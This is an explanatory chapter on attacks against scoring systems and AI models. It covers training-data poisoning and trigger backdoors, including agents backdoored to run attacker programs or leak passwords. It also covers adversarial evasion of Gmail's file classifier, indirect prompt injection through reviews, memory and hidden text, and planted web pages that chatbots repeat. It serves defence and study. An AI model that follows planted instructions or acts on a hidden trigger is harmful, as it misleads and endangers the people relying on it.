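| Owner in the invented city | What avoiding a visit is worth | Points affordable at $50 each | Points affordable at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fairly clean kitchen | $600 | 12 | 3 |
| Expects to fail | $8,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Doesn't know that reviews count | $600 | Doesn't try | Doesn't try |
| Refuses to buy reviews | $600 | Doesn't try | Doesn't try |

A restaurant with the highest possible score, 100, needs to lose only a little over 30 points, so an owner who expects to fail can lower any score enough, even at $200 a point. The first estimate assumed that the 40 restaurants scoring 82 or more could not do this, but their owners may have the most to hide. Raising the price per point mainly deters owners whose kitchens are fairly clean.

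The first estimate also assumed that all sixty owners could buy reviews at today's price. They would need about 40 each on average, or 2,400 in total, in a city that receives only 1,000 reviews a month. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) studies this situation, in which the price of a feature depends on how many people want it. A rush of buyers might push the price up, and 2,400 extra reviews should be easy to notice, so the 60 escapes are closer to an upper limit for owners with $600 at stake than to a forecast. The owners who expect to fail are too few to cause such a rush.

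For those few, a cap would work better than a higher price. The city could let favourable reviews lower a score by at most 3 points, however many arrive. If a restaurant scored 73 or more, its owner then couldn't use reviews to get it off the list, whatever they paid. The cap would discard some honest praise, but it needn't limit how far reports of illness raise a score. Rivals could exploit that, but they are a lesser threat than owners.

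An owner with $8,000 at stake who can no longer use reviews will look for the next cheapest method, as Smith did when the services began watching individual songs. In the invented city, that method may well be a bribe, so the city should do more second inspections of restaurants that passed the first when it introduces the cap.

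## Protecting the data the model learns from

A bribed inspector's false pass hides a dirty kitchen and also poisons the invented city's model. At the next retraining, the model learns from the pass as if it were correct, and it may then misjudge restaurants that had nothing to do with the bribe.

### What false examples do to a model

Each row in the training table shifts the model's predictions slightly towards the outcome recorded in that row. Suppose the invented city's table has 100 restaurants whose reviews mentioned stomach trouble, and 40 of them failed. Dishonest inspectors then add 20 false passes for similar restaurants. The failure rate in the table drops from 40 percent to 33 percent, and the model gives less weight to every mention of stomach trouble. This kind of poisoning, called general degradation, is the easiest to notice because the model does worse on ordinary cases.

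Targeted errors are harder to notice in a model's overall accuracy. If the false passes all go to restaurants whose reviews mention oysters, the model learns to predict passes for oyster bars. If 50 of the 5,000 restaurants are oyster bars, the model could misjudge every one of them and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The fifty owners who asked customers to mention "grandmother's lemon soup" failed because no inspector visited them. A corrupt inspector could supply the missing inspection results. Ten false passes at restaurants with that phrase in their reviews might teach the model to associate the phrase with a clean kitchen, and any owner who knew the phrase could use it later. Those ten inspections would be 0.2 percent of a year's 5,200. The city would test the model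 on ordinary reviews, which don't contain the phrase, and find it as accurate as before.

All three change the weights. Planted entries in an AI assistant's memory are a separate problem, because they change only what the model reads.

### How strangers reach the training data

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its website carried the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist and Nazi messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

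Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay learned the phrases it repeated. If Tay only repeated them, users abused a feature but didn't poison the data. Either way, Microsoft had let strangers' messages shape what the bot said in public within hours, which left no time for anyone to check the messages.

Outsiders can also change datasets that, unlike Tay's conversations, were never meant to take their input. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this and found ten popular datasets exposed. The first, split-view poisoning, works on image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. When a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put different pictures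 at the old addresses. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called the attack trivial and described buying enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of each dataset. For a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 pictures, and controlling them would have cost about $60 in 2022.

The second attack, frontrunning poisoning, works on datasets built from copies of a website made at predictable times. Many datasets use such copies of Wikipedia. An attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the copy.

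A recent study looked at a more ordinary route, the comment box. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a randomly chosen web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters for language and quality:

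$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. Graf and colleagues didn't post on real websites, and they acknowledge that hidden protections against bots could mean fewer pages can be poisoned than they estimated. They also found that text in automatically placed advertisements never reaches the model, because it doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

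### The study of 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the data an attacker controlled, often 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested whether share was the right measure. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

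The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack did not reliably work on any model. With 250, it worked on models of every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was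 no better protected.

Souly and colleagues then further trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. In those experiments, the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

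### Why a small percentage is no protection

In the study, 250 documents were enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, though they made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. A developer who assumes that an attacker must supply 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 million tokens, might conclude that poisoning is impractical. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, that would take about 155,000 documents, which overstates the attacker's work about 600 times. A larger dataset isn't safer, because it includes more material from strangers and the number of documents they need stays the same.

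The formula for planted signals in the previous section suggests why. If no ordinary record carries a group's mark, nothing in the clean data contradicts the group's signal, and the group's share of the data drops out of the formula. A poisoner who uses a rare trigger phrase is in nearly the same position. But the formula assumes that the model fits its data perfectly, so it can't explain why 100 documents were too few.

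Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than other attacks, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model.

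The experiments have limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, so there is some hope that fine-tuning would remove such backdoors.

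### What later experiments found

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only this stage, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

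The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest model. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests.

That success took about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. They ran this test once, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a lower success rate, 0.8 percent. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to more complicated behaviour.

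Fine-tuning experiments mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed differs between experiments. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) put the threshold near 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send a user's passwords to an attacker without mentioning it. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, and the attack's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent across four runs with almost identical training error. Clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but they helped to hide it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often misbehaved even without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

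The clearest disagreement comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to favor a person, country or religion instead of responding to a trigger. One model was told to love the target and wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and a filter removed every visible reference to the target. Other models trained on the answers still picked up the preference. The share of poisoned answers mattered in this attack, as 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible reason is that a general preference isn't tied to a rare trigger, so ordinary examples counteract it.

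Graf and colleagues also used poisoned data to make models prefer one of two competing companies, and found that later fine-tuning removed most of the preference. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the preference, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger models kept more of the backdoor. A developer can't assume from either result that model size will help remove the effects of poisoning.

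### Medical models

False medical statements in training data can be dangerous even without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent while scores on standard tests didn't change. Even 0.001 percent of a general dataset may be a large part of what it contains about one drug.

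Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and 81.3 percent of what it flagged was harmful, so about one warning in five was false. The defence also depends on the graph being accurate. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether someone could use machine-written text to corrupt such graphs, which are extracted from published papers.

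In hospitals, an attacker is more likely to be an employee than an outsider. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise several kinds of medical system. A technician who adds scans to a training set every day could supply that many without breaking into anything. The reviewers also point out that privacy rules can make it harder for investigators to spot a pattern by comparing records across patients and hospitals. However, their eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the detection delays they give, six months or more, are estimates. The review draws on earlier experiments and does not independently replicate them.

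### Artists who spoil their own pictures

Some people poison training data to protect their work. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free tools for artists, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024, which alter a picture in ways that people barely notice. Glaze disguises the artist's style so that a model imitates it badly. Nightshade alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model trained on it learns something closer to a cat. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil an image generator's response to a single prompt. They wanted to make scraping without permission so expensive that companies would prefer to buy a licence.

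This resembles the self-defence Albert and colleagues wrote about, and it has the same drawback, because the altered pictures affect anyone who collects them, including researchers the artist might have been glad to help. The protection also may not last. In 2025 another group published LightShed, a program that detects and removes such alterations. Instead of competing with artists in this way, a developer can ask for permission, since an artist who has agreed to a licence has no reason to supply a spoiled file.

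### Records of origin and checked copies

Defence starts with provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced guidance on this from US security agencies and their foreign partners. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance calls for provenance checks, digital signatures and proof of source for every dataset an organisation gets from outside. It also calls for screening these datasets for malicious and inaccurate content.

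For the invented city, this means storing the inspector's name and the time of the visit with each result, and the account and date with each review. Storage is cheap, but the city doesn't run the review site and would have to negotiate for the account details. The records wouldn't expose a bribed inspector, because a false pass would carry the inspector's real signature. But if somebody later reports the bribe, the city can find every other result from the same inspector.

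Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance to give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or to separate comments from the main text. They didn't test either idea. Both would also discard honest discussion, and neither would help if the attacker owned the page.

To protect a dataset from later changes, the person who compiles it computes a hash for each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the file can compute the hash again and check that it matches. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, so the dataset shrinks over time. It also can't detect files that were already poisoned when the dataset was compiled.

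The compiler can defend against frontrunning by copying pages in a random order, or by waiting before using new edits so that moderators have time to remove bad ones. The invented city could train only on reviews that are at least 30 days old and still online. This would give the review site a month to delete fakes, but the model would learn about new kinds of complaint a month late.

### Caps, averages and medians

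Limiting each source's influence protects a dataset from a source that nobody suspects. The developer has to express the limit as an amount. If each website can supply at most 0.001 percent of a 260-billion-token dataset, one site can still contribute 2.6 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study totalled only 420,000. A limit of ten documents per website would be tighter, but an attacker could get around it with 25 websites, and the developer would lose most of the text from large, reliable sites.

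Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values without asking who sent them. Suppose the invented city asks diners to rate how dirty a restaurant is from 0 to 10. Ten honest diners each answer 2, and a rival adds two forged reports of 10. The mean rises from 2 to

$$\frac{10\times2+2\times10}{12}=\frac{40}{12}\approx3.3$$

The median is the middle value when the reports are in order, or the average of the middle two. Here the sixth and seventh reports are both 2, so the median stays at 2. It holds until the forged reports are as numerous as the honest ones:

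| Forged reports of 10, added to ten honest reports of 2 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 10 |

With eleven forged reviews, the median is worse than the mean because the honest diners' ratings have no effect on the median. Twenty bought reviews cost $100, so a rival could afford eleven.

The median can also fail with far fewer forged reports if honest people disagree. Suppose the ten honest reports are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 8. Their median is 3 and their mean is 4.1. Two forged 10s raise the median to 5 and the mean to 5.1, so the median moves about twice as far. A city that uses medians should check how much honest reports vary, especially for restaurants with few of them.

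Even when nobody cheats, the median can obscure a serious problem that only a few people report. If ten diners had a good meal and two saw rats, a median of 2 doesn't reflect the rats. The city could use the median for general ratings and have a clerk read any report of illness or vermin.

### Filters and trusted samples

Poisoned text may be harder to spot than a forged 10 among 2s because it can look like any other text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which combines how much of the poison a filter finds with how many of the examples it flags are poisoned. A perfect score is 1. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for pictures with captions. Its filter looks for patterns shared by groups of examples, and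 it suppressed attacks in 19 set-ups. However, it also removes harmless data from clean datasets, and attackers who know how it works remain a problem.

Even a good filter discards many clean documents when the dataset is large. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter removes 90 percent of the poisoned documents and 1 percent of the clean ones. The developer loses about a million clean documents, and 25 poisoned ones remain, which is probably too few for a simple backdoor. An attacker who expected this filter could plant 2,500 poisoned documents and still get 250 through.

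Defenders can also look for poisoned examples by comparing the data with a trusted sample. Draganov and colleagues tried an unrealistically strong version of this, comparing word counts in a poisoned dataset and a clean version of the same data. They also told a language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove suspicious examples, and had another model reword every answer. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed the planted preference, though less often when the preference was activated by a trigger. In most of these tests the whole dataset was poisoned, which favours the attacker, but a company that buys all its fine-tuning data from one supplier would be in that position.

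Checking a dataset piece by piece can also miss data that changes a model's behavior only when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and asked it, as a user called Michael, for 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained a new model on these lists plus 100,000 similar ones that a model without those instructions had written for other users. The new model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

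They explain this as a matter of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name. The clean lists show the task without the name. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The experiments used small models, mostly in fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how often this happens elsewhere. But a developer who tests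 a supplier's data alone and finds nothing wrong should test it again in the final mixture.

In the invented city, the best trusted sample would come from the 20 weekly rota visits, which reviews can't influence, with a second inspector checking some of the results. If the model chose those 20 visits instead, they would probably go to dirtier kitchens. The rota would show whether the model was getting worse in general, but it probably wouldn't expose a backdoor. If 15 owners used the lemon soup phrase, the 1,040 rota visits in a year would reach about three of them, and the city could easily take three dirty kitchens with low scores for ordinary mistakes.

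### Retraining without a source

When a source turns out to be bad, the developer needs to be able to remove its data and retrain the model. This is easy in the invented city. If each inspector makes five visits a week, one corrupt inspector contributes 260 results in a year. A clerk can delete those rows and have a new model the same day, provided that the city recorded who made each visit.

Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a large language model may require retraining it from the beginning. Further training on clean data takes less computation, but it weakened the German backdoor only slowly and failed to remove the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. A developer can prepare by training on the least trusted sources last and saving a copy of the weights just before adding them. Then only the final part of training has to be repeated, but the developer needs more control over the order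 in which the model sees its data.

The city can also check whether a source is bad by retraining without it. It could train 20 extra models, each without one inspector's results, and look for restaurants whose scores change sharply. This could miss two corrupt inspectors who recorded the same kind of false pass, because either one's results might be enough to keep the backdoor. It could also lead the city to blame an honest source. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, removing the 100,000 clean lists would have stopped the German answers, so an investigator might have blamed the honest supplier. Before accusing anyone, the city should send a second inspector to the restaurants whose scores changed.

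## Protecting what the system reads when it makes a prediction

A second inspector can keep false passes out of the invented city's training table. But the trained model still scores restaurants using this week's complaints and reviews, which nobody has checked. Someone who wants a different score can change those complaints and reviews without touching the training data.

### Getting past a classifier

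A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Evasion means changing the input so that the score crosses the threshold while the facts stay the same. Suppose a restaurant customer in the invented city falls ill, and the owner offers a refund if the review says "a rough night afterwards" instead of "food poisoning". People who read the review will still understand it, but the city's model, which counts reviews that mention illness, doesn't count this one and gives the restaurant 69 instead of 72.

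When a model adds up many small signals, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In the simplest case, the model multiplies each input value by a weight *w* and adds the results. If an attacker changes every value by at most *ε*, the score can move by as much as

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If a picture has 10,000 pixels and their weights average 0.01 in size, changing each pixel's brightness by 0.1, on a scale that runs to 255, can move the score by 10 points, although no pixel looks different. In more complicated models, the attacker gets the same information from gradients instead of weights.

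Gmail's protection against malicious attachments depended partly on a model with this weakness. Running every scanner on every attachment would take too long, so Gmail first identifies an attachment's type and then sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the programs that identify the type is a neural network called Magika, whose weights Google had also released to the public. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) changed 13 bytes in files of several common types and made Magika misidentify 90 percent of them. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF past the whole system to a second account of their own, which took further changes because Gmail also makes other checks.

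Magika's developers built it to be accurate on ordinary files and never claimed that it could resist an attack. Gmail then relied on it for a security decision. Nasr and colleagues present the case as an exception to the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients, since fooling Magika, which sorts the files, was easier than writing malware that a specialised scanner would miss. They don't report any case of a criminal fooling Magika.

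To repair the model, they first tried training it on altered files. Training it to withstand 10 changed bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and training it to withstand 15 lowered accuracy below 90 percent. Google instead adopted a version that scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it, which adds less than a microsecond. Someone who studies the public copy now learns little about the private one. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The repair would not stop someone who obtained the private model or could test enough files on Gmail.

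### When content and instructions share the same text

Suppose the invented city now uses a language model to read a restaurant's recent reviews and report how many mention illness. Three of one restaurant's twelve reviews do. The owner posts a thirteenth that praises the soup and ends with an instruction to the model to report no illness. If the model follows the instruction, the count drops from three to zero. Each mention adds 3 points to the restaurant's score, so the score falls from 76 to 67.

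This is indirect prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in a page, file or link as an instruction although its user did not write it. The diner's reworded review hid one case of illness, while the owner's sentence changed how the model handled everyone else's reviews too. If the model had been able to send email, a similar sentence might have made it do that.

Older software can keep commands and data apart. A database can accept a review through a channel that only stores text, so it won't run anything in the review as a command. A language model receives the city's instructions and the diners' reviews as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should follow. Its developers can mark where the reviews begin and train the model to ignore instructions after that point. This training makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but doesn't rule it out. Developers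 can't just remove the ability to follow unfamiliar written instructions, because the model needs it to be useful.

The planted text may come from a web page, an attached file or the notes that some products let the assistant keep between conversations. A planted note can do more damage than a page, because the assistant may consult it in every later conversation. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists prompt injection and evasion separately among eleven types of attack. The two also need different defenses. Google could make Magika harder to fool by scrambling its input, but a language model has to be able to read the text.

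### Businesses that asked to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of companies that were trying to plant such notes to promote themselves. The companies put a button on their websites that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All of them were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding the buttons was already available, and its makers advertised it as a way to be cited more often.

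The study counted attempts but didn't measure how often an assistant stored the note or how much its advice changed afterwards. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Several tricks that people had reported against its Copilot assistant no longer worked. The figure of 50 can't be converted to a rate because Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined. The study would also have missed any company whose links nobody emailed.

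Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although it puts nothing in the training data. That makes it easier to undo than the poisoning in the previous section, since a user who suspects something can delete the entry from the list of saved memories. Microsoft also warns that many of the websites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as a reliable source may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

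### Hidden text in manuscripts and job applications

Other people hide instructions in documents that they expect software to judge. In July 2025, the news organisation Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden text that asked AI reviewers for a favourable review. The text was white or extremely small, so a person would probably overlook it. The count includes only papers the reporters found on one public website, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is.

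Institutions disagreed about how to respond. An author at KAIST, a South Korean university, said a paper would be withdrawn, and the university promised guidelines on the use of AI. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who give their work to AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning declared that hiding instructions to get a good review was misconduct. In 2026 it used hidden instructions itself to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instructions made machine-written reviews include particular phrases, and the conference rejected nearly 500 papers by reviewers who had broken the agreement.

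Hidden text seems to be more common in job applications. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding it in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, put the share at 1 percent for the first half of that year. The two companies deal with different applicants and may count different things. Some hidden text is just a list of keywords, a much older trick that gives the software no instructions. Some recruiters reject anyone they catch using hidden text. Employers can make it much less tempting by giving the model only the text that a person would see on the page, though a visible instruction would still reach the model.

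### A false page on an empty topic

A page can also change an assistant's answers without containing any instructions. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, according to Germain's report, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to take it more seriously.

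Despite Schneier's title, the assistants probably found the page by searching the web, not in their training data, because companies don't normally retrain their models within a day. Germain didn't count how often each assistant repeated the claim.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick by publishing an article that claimed the title for herself, but an assistant still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that his page had gained support from several blog posts and his BBC article, even though the BBC article said that the claim was false. If he is right, the assistant gave weight to other pages for repeating the claim and put too little weight on what they said about it, much as PageRank counted a link regardless of why somebody had made it.

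Germain had chosen a subject on which nobody else had written. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for it was a flat line. The topic was a data void, like Sutherland Springs before the shooting. If an assistant finds *h* honest pages and *p* planted ones and can't tell them apart, the planted share of what it reads is

$$\frac{p}{p+h}$$

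One false page makes almost no difference to an answer about Plato's main ideas, because *h* is very large, but it supplied the whole answer to Germain's question, where *h* was zero. Obscure topics also have few readers who would notice a mistake and publish a correction.

Most restaurants in the invented city are close to being data voids. The city's 5,000 restaurants receive 1,000 reviews a month in total, an average of 2.4 per restaurant per year. One planted review at an average restaurant would make up about 29 percent of its reviews for the year. Popular restaurants receive more than their share, which leaves many others with none.

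Small shops have a similar problem. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's, most often for smaller brands. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and only 9 percent warned against it. The test doesn't show whether the owners of those sites tried to influence the assistants.

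### How often planted pages reach the answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a test similar to Germain's under controlled conditions. They put 120 questions to ten AI search services, six from the Chinese web and four from the English one, to learn which websites each cited. Then they used ordinary accounts to publish articles on websites that the services cited often. Each article contained invented names or figures that had appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise them if a service repeated them.

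| Subject of the planted articles | Services that cited them within a week | Answers citing them, after the first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| An opinion on a subject already widely discussed | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table overstate an ordinary user's risk, because they leave out services that never cited the articles and the days before a service first did. Over the whole week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5 percent repeated an invented detail. The opinion did badly, as one would expect from the idea of a data void, but so did the invented product, even though nobody had written about it before. Perhaps the questions about the product, which asked for comparisons and buying advice,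 led the services to pages about real products. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate a single cause.

The choice of website made a large difference. In five paired tests, an article on a site the services favoured always appeared in answers before a matching article on a site they rarely cited. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles to appear at all. The researchers' own website received no citations in a week, even with 40 articles. Germain's success with a personal website does not fit this pattern well, but a working journalist's site may have had a standing that a new site lacked.

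The researchers deleted everything after eleven days, but some services were still citing the articles when the experiment ended four days later. An operator who gets a false page taken down should therefore check the answers again.

They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five websites. Within another hour, one service, Doubao, had cited a post and repeated the invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it shows only that this kind of paid promotion can work.

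Carrying out dozens of searches may not make an assistant much harder to mislead. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that the searches often lead back to the same few pages. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages that three open agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions about one group of products.

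The researchers then altered the search results that reached the agents, without changing anything on the real web. When they added as few as 13 words to one result, the agents mentioned an invented product or business in 38 to 51 percent of the reports where they had received that result. One agent highly recommended a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. The researchers couldn't run the same test on commercial agents because those agents' searches take place on the companies' own servers. But they found that 12.1 percent of the citations in Gemini's research reports went to pages where the public can post.

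### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some governments may also be trying to influence chatbots by publishing false claims online. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, said that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda aimed to influence chatbots instead of persuading readers directly. The network had published 3.6 million articles in a year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers.

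Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for chance, and collected 416 answers. Only 21, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers referred to a Pravda website, and only four of these used it to support the claim. The references came almost entirely from questions about obscure details that reputable news organisations had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were running into data voids and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

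Alyukov and colleagues are right that the obscure questions inflated NewsGuard's figure, but a data void and deliberate manipulation can occur together, since somebody wrote the articles that the chatbots found there. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states deliberately target such gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that people can create them artificially. A low average failure rate is also not reassuring if the failures are concentrated on the questions that a propagandist cares about, just as Google's high average quality did not help people searching for "miserable failure".

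A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. With NewsGuard, NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots corrected the false claims about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to correct the story in most cases. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

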